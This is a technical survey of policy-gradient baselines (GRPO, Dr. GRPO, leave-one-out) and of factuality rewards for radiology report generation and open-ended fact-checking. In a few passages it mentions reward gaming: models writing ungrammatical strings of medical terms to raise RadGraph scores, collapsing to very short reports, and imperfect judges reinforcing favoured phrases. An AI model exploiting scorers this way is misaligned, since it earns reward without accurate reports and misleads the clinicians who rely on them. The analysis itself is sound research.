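Suppose the report writer produces two reports, each mentioning the finding with probability $p$, and both earn 1 if they agree about the finding and 0 if they disagree. The chance of agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 at $p = 0.2$. Its gradient with respect to the logit is −0.192, because mentioning the finding less often would make the reports agree more. But the two rewards are always equal, so subtracting one from the other makes the leave-one-out estimate of this gradient zero in every sample.

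The proof fails because the other report's reward now depends on this report. Scoring each text separately avoids the problem. A baseline from outside the group, such as a running average of rewards on earlier inputs, also avoids it, provided that the update credits each text with its effect on all the rewards in the group.

### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to train a mathematical model without PPO's value network. It samples a group of $G$ texts for each question, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

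$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The mean includes the text's own reward, which seems to break the independence rule. The damage is only a constant factor, as Liu and colleagues show:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\right)$$

With four texts, subtracting the group mean gives three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for this, but dividing by $s$ is a bigger change.

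GRPO also borrows PPO's limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as this ratio for token $t$ in text $i$, and $T_i$ as the number of tokens in that text, each text contributes an average over its tokens:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

GRPO maximizes the mean of $h_i$ over the group, minus a KL penalty. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.

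Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. If its text has a positive advantage, the token's term in the objective raises its probability until it reaches 0.12, after which the clipped term is constant and has no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the term stops lowering the probability at 0.08. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so if the advantage is positive but the token's probability has fallen to 0.05, the term still raises it. Clipping does not strictly limit the probability, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

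Clipping only matters if training takes several steps on the same samples. At the first step, the current model is the one that wrote the texts, so every ratio is 1. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update before sampling again, so clipping would have had no effect. In the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

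### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a model writes one group of four reports that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and a second group that score 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.700. For each group, the table shows the advantage of the best report, then the advantage of each of the others.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.2 and −0.067 | 0.001 and −0.00033 |
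| Group mean | 0.15 and −0.05 | 0.00075 and −0.00025 |
| GRPO | 1.73 and −0.58 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

GRPO treats a score gap of 0.001 the same as a gap of 0.2, so its average update does not follow the gradient of the expected reward. If the report writer samples groups of four equal-length reports, the GRPO update to the logit averages 0.265 for both gaps, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. The true gradient is 0.032 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.00016 for a gap of 0.001.

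This matters for factuality rewards because their scorers are imperfect. A language-model judge might score four equally accurate answers 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.700. If the difference is random, the resulting updates cancel out over many groups, but each one adds as much noise as a real difference of 0.2 would add signal. If the judge consistently prefers some phrase, even slightly, training reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would reinforce a correct diagnosis.

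*Cord* (2026), which trains another kind of language model, does not divide by the standard deviation because it depends on the text's own reward, so dividing by it would break the independence that the proof requires. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division also gives a lone success or failure in a group of $K$ a weight of about $\sqrt{K}$. In a GRPO group of 64, a single correct answer has an advantage of 7.9, while correct answers in an evenly split group have an advantage of 1. If a fact-checker wrongly passes one false answer in 64, a question that the model cannot answer will produce about one false answer with this large advantage per group.

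Leave-one-out advantages depend on the scorer's units. For example, Butt and colleagues used rewards of 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, which produces much larger raw updates than a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes this dependence, but so does dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. The batch's standard deviation is the same for every question, so a group with tiny reward differences keeps its tiny advantages.

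Dividing by each group's standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. For a binary reward and success rate $p$, the division multiplies a question's gradient by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. This factor is 2 for a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 0.1 and 10 at 0.01. Training in effect raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near 0 and 1, instead of $p$. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Someone who cares most about rare successes might want this weighting, but choosing the weights deliberately is better than letting the standard deviation set them.

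### Dividing by length

The GRPO objective also divides by the length of each text. Suppose two false answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 400, both have an advantage of −0.5. The weight on each token is −0.005 in the short answer and −0.00125 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer less. Among correct answers, short ones get a stronger push per token. Training therefore favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. When a chatbot answers open questions, a longer wrong answer can also contain more false claims.

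Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. Its advantage is $r_i - \bar r$, and it replaces the length with the same constant for every text. Apart from clipping and a constant factor, this is the leave-one-out method. It takes no more compute than GRPO, but the size of its updates again depends on the scorer's units.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, answers grew longer while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that some of the lengthening that other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning came from GRPO's formula. They also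 examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by length as GRPO does, although the PPO objective does not.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the choice of normalization made little difference to accuracy in a short run. It tested several variants by training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for the single standard run. Dr. GRPO's average lead is smaller than the difference between its two runs.

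Both studies used exact checks of a final answer, so a small score difference couldn't be an artifact of the scorer. Factual precision and clinical scores vary more finely, so groups with tiny score differences are probably more common. The argument against dividing by the group's standard deviation is therefore stronger for these rewards than the mathematics results suggest, but neither study tested this.

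### Groups that provide no signal

If every text in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. With a binary reward and success rate $p$, the probability of such a uniform group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model passes a fact-check one time in ten, all the answers in a group of four will get the same result 66% of the time, nearly always because they all fail. Generating and checking these wasted groups still takes compute. The problem returns as the model improves, and at a pass rate of 90% just as many groups are wasted, nearly always because all four answers pass.

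Larger groups are less likely to be uniform, but they require more samples per prompt. At a success rate of 0.1, the share of uniform groups is 43% with eight samples, 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64. A graded reward such as factual precision makes exact ties less likely, but near-ties are then a problem because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Another remedy is to discard uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

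*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward biases the baseline. The group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over all groups, but in the mixed groups that remain, it is on average too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. With a success rate of 0.1 and groups of four, the mean in mixed groups averages 0.29. A correct answer in these groups has an average advantage of 0.68, although its reward exceeds the true success rate by 0.9. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard questions, and they prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

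The effect on the gradient is milder than the title suggests. Multiplying 0.68 by the constant $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, brings it back to 0.90. Uniform groups contribute zero to the gradient, so without the division by the standard deviation, discarding them only divides a question's average gradient by the probability of a mixed group and leaves its direction unchanged. If training replaces the discarded groups with new ones, hard questions gain influence, because the weight of a question with a success rate of 0.1 rises by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.14 for a question with a success rate of 0.5.

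Yang and colleagues correct the advantages with weights that depend on each question's difficulty and on the model's recent success rate. Adding these weights to GRPO and its variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gains may show that extra weight on hard questions is useful, whether or not the original gradient was biased.

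## Clinical accuracy scores as rewards

Researchers first tested factuality rewards on radiology reports because these are unusually easy to check. Zhang and colleagues chose chest X-rays because the reports contain relatively few facts, and those facts are less ambiguous than the ones in ordinary text. Hospitals also keep a radiologist's report for each examination, so a scorer can compare the generated report with it. MIMIC-CXR, the public collection that most later studies use, contains 377,110 chest X-rays from about 228,000 examinations at a Boston hospital, along with the radiologists' reports.

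A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes what the radiologist sees, and an impression, which summarizes the findings. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the impression from the findings, while most later models write the findings from the image.

### Labels for a fixed list of findings

The simplest scorers reduce a report to a checklist. The rule-based CheXpert labeler covers 14 observations, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs. Compared with radiologists' own labels, it had an F1 score above 95%. F1 combines precision and recall:

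$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In the F1 score, $TP$ is the number of findings that both the generated report and the reference describe as present, $FP$ is the number that only the generated report describes as present, and $FN$ is the number that only the reference does. CheXbert, a later labeler, extracts the same 14 observations with a neural network instead of rules.

F1 is more informative than simple agreement when a finding is rare. If 3% of patients have a pneumothorax, a model that never reports one agrees with the radiologist 97% of the time, but its F1 for pneumothorax is zero. Studies report micro F1, which pools the counts for all findings, so common findings dominate it. They also report macro F1, which averages the findings' individual scores, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

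These labels omit many details. For example, they record fluid around the lungs but not its side or amount. Zhang and colleagues also treated uncertain findings as present, so "pneumonia is likely" and "pneumonia is present" earned the same reward.

### Matching entities and relations

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared more of the text. Their first scorer extracts the medical entities from the generated and reference reports and computes the F1 between the two sets. But "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" contain the same entity, so their second scorer adds a check for contradictions. It takes the generated sentence that contains an entity, finds the most similar sentence in the reference, and uses a neural model to check whether the two contradict each other. If they do, the entity doesn't count. Delbrouck and colleagues object that the check relies on another model to pair the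 right sentences, and that the entity extractor was built for biomedical text in general, not for chest X-rays.

RadGraph makes the pairing unnecessary by recording the status of each entity. Radiologists annotated 500 reports with 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, and a neural model learned to produce similar annotations. Each entity is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is present, absent or uncertain. Relations link the entities, so an opacity can be located at a lobe, for example, or suggest an infection.

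Delbrouck and colleagues turned these graphs into three rewards, which later work calls simple, partial and complete. Each is an F1 score over the items in the two graphs:

- Simple: an entity matches if its word and its label are the same in both reports.
- Partial: the reports must also agree on whether the entity has a relation pointing to some other entity, but not on which one.
- Complete: the type of relation and the entity it points to must match as well.

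Suppose a radiologist writes "Increased right lower lobe opacity suggests infection. No pneumothorax." Delbrouck and colleagues annotate a report like this with seven entities. "Right", "lower" and "lobe" are anatomy, "increased", "opacity" and "infection" are present observations, and "pneumothorax" is an absent one.

A model writes "Increased opacity in the left lung. No pneumothorax." This has five entities, of which "increased", "opacity" and "pneumothorax" match the reference. The simple score is

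$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{5 + 7} = 0.50$$

The partial score is also 0.50 because "increased" and "opacity" point to something in both reports, and "pneumothorax" points to nothing in either. Under the complete score, "opacity" no longer matches because it points to a lung instead of a lobe. The reference now has eight items, since its "opacity" has two relations, so the score is $2 \times 2/(5+8) = 0.31$. The table compares this report with two others.

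| Generated report | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased opacity in the right lower lobe. No pneumothorax. | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Increased opacity. No pneumothorax. | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Increased opacity in the left lung. No pneumothorax. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The partial score ranks the report with the wrong lung above the one that gives no location, because it gives credit for naming any location. All three scores also weight every entity equally, so the first report loses only 0.08 on the simple score for leaving out the suspected infection, which may be the most important word in the reference.

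### Composite scores and language-model judges

RadCliQ, published in 2023, combines RadGraph F1, CheXbert label similarity, BERTScore, and BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. Its designers chose the combination to agree with radiologists' judgments. A lower RadCliQ is better, so training uses its negative or combines the component scores directly. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) reports that RadCliQ agrees with experts better than BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1 alone.

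RadCliQ is slow to compute during training. RadGraph could process only one report at a time, so Gundersen and colleagues ran 32 copies of the scorer in parallel. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) avoided this delay in its RadCliQ comparison runs by generating and scoring four reports per image before training began. This saves computation, but the reports become outdated as the model changes.

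Two other scorers use a language model as a judge. GREEN compares a generated report with the reference and counts matched findings and clinically significant errors, such as a false finding, a missing one, or the wrong location or severity:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

A report with four matched findings and one significant error gets a GREEN score of 0.8. Unlike RadGraph, GREEN can avoid penalizing a missing adjective that makes no difference to the patient, but this depends on which errors the judge classifies as significant.

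CheXprompt has a language model count the clinical errors in a report. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this count $n$ into a reward of $1/(n+1)$. Removing an error therefore raises the reward much more when the report has few errors than when it has many. Going from one error to none adds 0.5, while going from five to four adds 0.03.

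### Testing the idea on written findings

Guanxiong Liu and colleagues (2019) had already used CheXpert label accuracy as a reward for a model that writes reports from images. Zhang and colleagues ran the founding experiment for summaries, which separates the effects of the factual reward and a word-overlap reward. They collected about 131,000 reports from Stanford's hospital and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital, and tested on reports written after the training reports. All the models started from the same likelihood-trained summarizer, and reinforcement learning used the self-critical baseline. The table gives ROUGE-L and the macro F1 of the CheXpert labels.

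| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| Word-overlap reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The factual reward raised factual F1 at Stanford by 10 points, but word overlap alone raised it by 7.3. This is surprising because word overlap can score a summary with the diagnosis reversed higher than a correct one. A likely explanation is that the likelihood-trained model overused stock phrases. On Stanford's validation data, the sentence "no significant interval change" appeared in 34% of its summaries, 24% of those from the model trained on both rewards, and 17% of the radiologists'. When the radiologist has listed several findings, this sentence scores badly on both word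 overlap and facts, so either reward discourages it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training on whole-text scores than for the factual scorer, which added 2.7 points over word overlap at Stanford and 2.1 at Rhode Island.

The gains were also uneven. With both rewards, F1 for pneumothorax at Stanford rose from 69.5 to 82.9, while F1 for pneumonia barely moved, from 46.7 to 46.8. Repeating the training from a different random start gave about the same overall gain but spread it differently across the findings, so a hospital could not count on improvement in the diagnosis it cared about most.

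The same labeler provided both the reward and the factual F1, so some of the increase could reflect the labeler's quirks. Two radiologists therefore compared summaries for 50 Stanford cases without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows how the model trained on both rewards fared against the likelihood-trained model.

| Criterion | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness and completeness | 31% | 55% | 14% |
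| Fluency | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Overall quality | 48% | 24% | 28% |

The radiologists confirmed the improvement in correctness, though more than half of the comparisons were ties. They also found a problem that the labeler could not detect. One summary from the trained model ended with "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration", and the factual reward doesn't discourage such repetition because repeating a diagnosis doesn't change its label. The trained model's summaries were more correct than the human-written ones in 23% of comparisons and less correct in 28%.

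### From images to reports

Writing findings from an image is harder because the model has to detect the abnormality as well as describe it. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a small model on about 152,000 MIMIC-CXR examples, first with likelihood training and then with one of the RadGraph rewards. They gave RadGraph and BERTScore equal weight and kept a small amount of likelihood training, because a model can raise its RadGraph score by writing ungrammatical strings of medical terms.

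The table compares their models with the earlier one by Miura and colleagues. CheXbert F1 covers five common observations, and the entity score includes the contradiction check.

| Training | CheXbert F1 | Entity score | RadGraph partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.8 | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| Miura and colleagues, contradiction check | 56.7 | 37.9 | – |
| RadGraph simple | 59.4 | 42.7 | 32.5 |
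| RadGraph partial | 62.2 | 43.3 | 34.7 |
| RadGraph complete | 51.4 | 40.9 | 31.6 |

The rise in CheXbert from 44.8 to 62.2 is better evidence of improvement than a rise in RadGraph, because CheXbert was not part of the reward. But the reward also included BERTScore, and no run used BERTScore alone, so it is unclear how much RadGraph contributed. On a second collection of reports, from Indiana University, the same model improved from 33.1 to 49.1 without being trained on them.

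The most detailed reward gave the smallest gain in CheXbert F1. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that it was too strict. Only 20.4% of the relations that its model generated were fully correct, and the rest earned no reward, even if they were partly right. For the model trained on the partial reward, 38.7% of relations counted as correct under that reward's looser rule. A reward can measure quality more faithfully and still be less useful for training if the model rarely receives it.

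The best model almost stopped expressing uncertainty. Of the words that described uncertain observations in the reference reports, it reproduced none with the correct label and presented 30% as definitely present or absent. The likelihood-trained model did little better, with a recall of 3%. RadGraph distinguishes uncertain findings from definite ones, but uncertain findings are rare, so a model loses little reward by never writing one. The difference between a possible pneumonia and a definite one can be important to a radiologist.

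Two radiologists also compared up to 100 pairs of reports from the partial model and the contradiction-check model against the X-rays. On average, both preferred the partial model. The extra quality required much more computation, since one pass through the data took 7 to 10 hours instead of 50 minutes.

### Larger models and mixed rewards

Gundersen and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-VL, a general model with eight billion parameters that takes images and text as input. They trained a version called RadVLM on more than a million radiology examples. They then ran GRPO on both the original model and RadVLM for 300 steps, sampling eight reports per image and using negative RadCliQ as the reward. They also evaluated quality with GREEN, a metric that was not part of the reward.

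| Model | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 35.3 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| RadVLM | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| RadVLM with reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |

The rise in GREEN from 29.1 to 32.7 suggests that RadVLM's reports improved in ways that RadCliQ did not directly reward. But GREEN and RadCliQ compare each report with the same reference, so the rise isn't fully independent evidence. The choice of reward also mattered, since training on RadGraph F1 alone produced very short reports.

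Macro F1 rose much less than micro F1, so the gains were mostly in common findings. This pattern is clearest in the general model. Reinforcement learning doubled its RadGraph F1, raising it above RadVLM's score before reinforcement learning, but its macro F1 stayed far below RadVLM's. This is expected, because comparing eight sampled reports cannot teach the model to mention a rare finding that appears in none of them.

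Gundersen and colleagues also trained versions that reason in text before writing the report, but these were no better. The reasoning version of RadVLM reached a micro F1 of 56.3, compared with 57.0 for the direct version.

UniRG-CXR, the model that Liu and colleagues trained at Microsoft Research, uses the same Qwen3-VL model but more varied data, with over 560,000 examinations from more than 80 institutions. Its reinforcement learning has two steps. The first maximizes a weighted sum of the main components of RadCliQ:

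$$r = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph } F_1$$

The second step adds the CheXprompt reward with a weight of 0.5 and a KL penalty relative to the model from the first step. On MIMIC-CXR, training in one step lowered the final score by 11.4% with a single reward and by 4.9% with the combined reward. Omitting the KL penalty lowered it by 2.4%. The score was the inverse of RadCliQ, which favors a method that optimizes RadCliQ's components.

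A simpler comparison on MIMIC-CXR supports using likelihood training first. Inverse RadCliQ was 1.11 with both methods, compared with 0.96 with likelihood training alone and 0.95 with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than likelihood training alone on BERTScore and CheXbert similarity but clearly worse on RadGraph F1 (0.198 compared with 0.236). Liu and colleagues attribute this to RadGraph's sensitivity to exact wording, because a model learns that wording more directly by imitating reports.

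Performance at new hospitals is a stronger test, because reporting habits differ between institutions. Liu and colleagues tested UniRG-CXR on Indiana University reports, all of which they had left out of training, and on 11,815 examinations from a private collection. On the Indiana reports, its inverse RadCliQ was 2.01, compared with 1.48 for each of the two next-best systems. On the private examinations, it was 1.11, compared with 0.92. So the improvement extended beyond the hospitals that supplied the training reports. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the other systems also differed in their data and design.

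Four radiologists then examined reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models alongside the X-rays. They rated the reports from 1 to 5 and counted clinically significant errors, shown here as averages per report.

| Model | Overall | Factual accuracy | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
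| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

UniRG-CXR made about 40% fewer significant false statements than GPT-5, a general-purpose model, but only 10% fewer significant omissions, and it still averaged nearly one such omission per report. The radiologists agreed with one another only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.54, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

Later models have started using former test measures as rewards. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) combined BERTScore and RadGraph with GREEN, which Gundersen and colleagues had held out for testing. GREEN could then no longer provide independent evidence, so Ranjit and colleagues tested with CRIMSON, a newer clinical measure, and report that it also showed gains.

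### Rewarding the steps before the report

A single score doesn't show which finding was wrong, a limitation that *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) also notes. So some of the newest radiology models describe parts of the image before they write the report, and the reward checks these descriptions too.

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) trains a model to list anatomical regions, draw a box around each one and describe what the image shows there. The spatial reward measures how well the boxes overlap the correct ones. The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 of the descriptions, but a description earns it only if the area its box shares with the correct box is more than 25% of the total area the two boxes cover. This stops the model from earning credit for a correct description of the wrong place.

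In tests with a quarter of the training data, the final report's RadGraph F1 was 21.2 with neither reward, 20.3 with the factual reward alone, 20.7 with the spatial reward alone and 23.7 with both. Over the full reinforcement learning stage, RadGraph F1 rose from 20.4 to 27.9. But RadGraph was also the reward, and the study's other measures compare wording, so these results don't show whether scores on a different clinical measure would also improve.

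*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, which goes further by looking at the image again as it reasons. When the model names a region, the system crops that part of the X-ray and feeds it back to the model, which interprets it before moving on. There are four rewards. One scores the boxes, two score the CheXbert labels of the reasoning and of the report, and the fourth is the report's RadGraph score, averaged over that score's three variants.

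The CheXbert rewards give more weight to rare findings, to counter the bias towards common ones. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of a finding's frequency, so a finding that is 100 times rarer counts 10 times as much. In a test on 142 images of abnormal chests, removing the frequency weights lowered macro F1 from 0.444 to 0.400 and left micro F1 unchanged at 0.505. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and contains few examples of the rarest findings.

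ARIVE divides each of the four rewards by its standard deviation within the group of five sampled reports, then averages them. This puts the rewards on a common scale but, as in ordinary GRPO, magnifies tiny differences. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) extends GRPO to three-dimensional CT scans, with a reward for abnormalities in each region. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

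On MIMIC-CXR, ARIVE's reinforcement learning stage raised CheXbert macro F1 from 0.410 to 0.437 and micro F1 from 0.550 to 0.603. The GREEN score, which was not used as a reward, rose from 0.320 to 0.360. The model has about five billion parameters, yet it scored higher on every clinical measure than Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion.

### One radiologist's report as the standard

All the report scores described here measure agreement with one human-written report. If $y^*$ is the reference and $s$ the scorer, the reward is

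$$r(x,y) = s(y, y^*)$$

The image $x$ affects the reward only through what the radiologist wrote about it. This matters when radiologists habitually leave out a visible finding.

Suppose radiologists mention a minor healed rib fracture in 40% of the reports where it is visible, and the scorer treats an unmentioned finding as absent. A generated report that mentions the fracture will agree with the reference 40% of the time, and one that omits it will agree 60% of the time. Training will teach the model to leave the fracture out, even when the model detects it. Consistent reporting habits like this one change what the model learns, while radiologists' random errors mostly add noise.

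References can also contain information that the image doesn't. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, and a model that sees only the current image can match "unchanged since the prior study" only by guessing. Musinguzi and colleagues removed such comparisons from the references, as Gundersen and colleagues did for their test reports. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the previous X-ray and report, which improved its scores. This is also closer to how radiologists work.

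*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model can earn reward without using the image. It trains a model to write a checklist for each X-ray, and a second model uses the checklist to judge whether a given sentence is true of the image. The images come in matched pairs whose correct verdicts differ, so an identical checklist for both gets exactly one right. This makes the first model's use of the image measurable, but the correct verdicts still come from radiologists' reports.

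ARIVE's evaluation provides the best evidence on how much the references matter. A radiologist graded reports for 100 cases from 1 (unusable) to 5 (directly usable), while viewing the X-ray and without knowing who or what had written them. The human-written references averaged 3.88, and 19% of them needed more than minor edits. ARIVE averaged 3.47, about the same as Qwen3.5 at 3.51, even though ARIVE had higher automatic scores.

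ARIVE and Qwen3.5 covered similar shares of the findings in the references (71% and 73%), but Qwen3.5 also reported 216 observations that the references did not contain, compared with 66 for ARIVE. Automatic scores penalize all of these additions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the grading radiologist, who could see the image, may have accepted some of them. They did not check the 216 observations individually, and a single radiologist did all the grading, so it is unknown how many were real findings that the original radiologist left out.

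Of these radiologist evaluations, only Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 50 cases tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The later evaluations compared different systems, so they show which reports radiologists preferred but not how much of that preference was due to the reward.

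## Fact-checking rewards for open-ended answers

Radiology scorers rely on a reference report, but a request for a biography usually has no reference answer, and two good biographies may share few facts. Scorers for open-ended answers therefore extract the claims and check each one against outside evidence.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three best-known scorers differ. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, uses an extraction method that suits only biographies. SAFE covers other subjects. It also rewrites claims to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore leaves out the relevance check because its designers argued that the check also removes many claims worth verifying. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and uses the surrounding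 sentences to interpret each one.

VeriScore can also estimate how complete an answer is. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its factual precision is $F/T$ and its recall is

$$\text{recall} = \min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},\,1\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain, usually set to the median number of claims in the answers under comparison. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.60. If $K$ is 20, its recall is 0.75 and its F1, which combines the two, is 0.67. $K$ is the weak point of this metric because it depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models changed the median enough to move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

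### Errors and costs of checking claims

Each step can go wrong. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore sometimes counted the same fact twice or treated a bare song title as a claim. It also gave full credit for true statements unrelated to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that wrote long answers.

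Retrieval causes a different error. If the search finds no support for a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages supported. Switching sources affected the scores more than any training method in the study.

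To test VeriScore's final judgment, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. For a reward, wrongly rejecting a claim is safer than wrongly accepting one, but it teaches the model to leave out true statements that are hard to confirm.

The checks also take a lot of computation and time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, timed the scorers on 50 answers. FActScore ran about 52 searches per answer. VeriScore ran 33, but its language models processed 336,000 tokens per answer. The two scorers took 198 and 235 seconds per answer with the steps in sequence, and about 11 seconds each with the steps in parallel.

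Some newer systems verify fewer claims or reuse evidence across them. *RLAC* (2025) trains a second model, a critic, to pick out a claim that is likely to be false, and verifies only that one. With this method, Qwen3-4B's FActScore on eight-sentence texts rose from 0.619 to 0.817. Incorrect claims fell from 12.1 to 4.8 per text, while the number of correct ones rose slightly. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to check a whole answer, so it can group related claims and reuse evidence it has already found.

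### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta were the first to use a claim-based scorer as the reward for training a model online, on long answers it had just written. They had found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, make more false claims than similar models without this training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7% precision on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

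Precision alone is a poor reward, since an answer with one true claim scores as well as an answer with 50. Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

The first part is almost the same as precision, but the extra 1 prevents division by zero and favors longer answers. On this part, an answer with one true claim out of one scores 0.50, and an answer with 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. The second part rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term discourages true but irrelevant text. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

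Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported. The first part is $30/41 = 0.73$. If $\mu$ is 0.1, winning the comparison adds 0.1, about as much as correcting four of the ten unsupported claims.

The formula also determines when adding a doubtful claim increases the reward. If a new claim has probability $q$ of being supported, the first part becomes $(F+q)/(T+2)$ on average. This is an increase if

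$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

In the example, where 30 of the 40 claims are supported, adding any claim with more than a 73% chance of being supported raises the model's expected reward. If only 12 of the 40 were supported, a 30% chance would be enough. The detail term lowers the 73% threshold to 72% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 65% with $\lambda = 0.1$. The main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$ because extra weight on detail brought back irrelevant statements.

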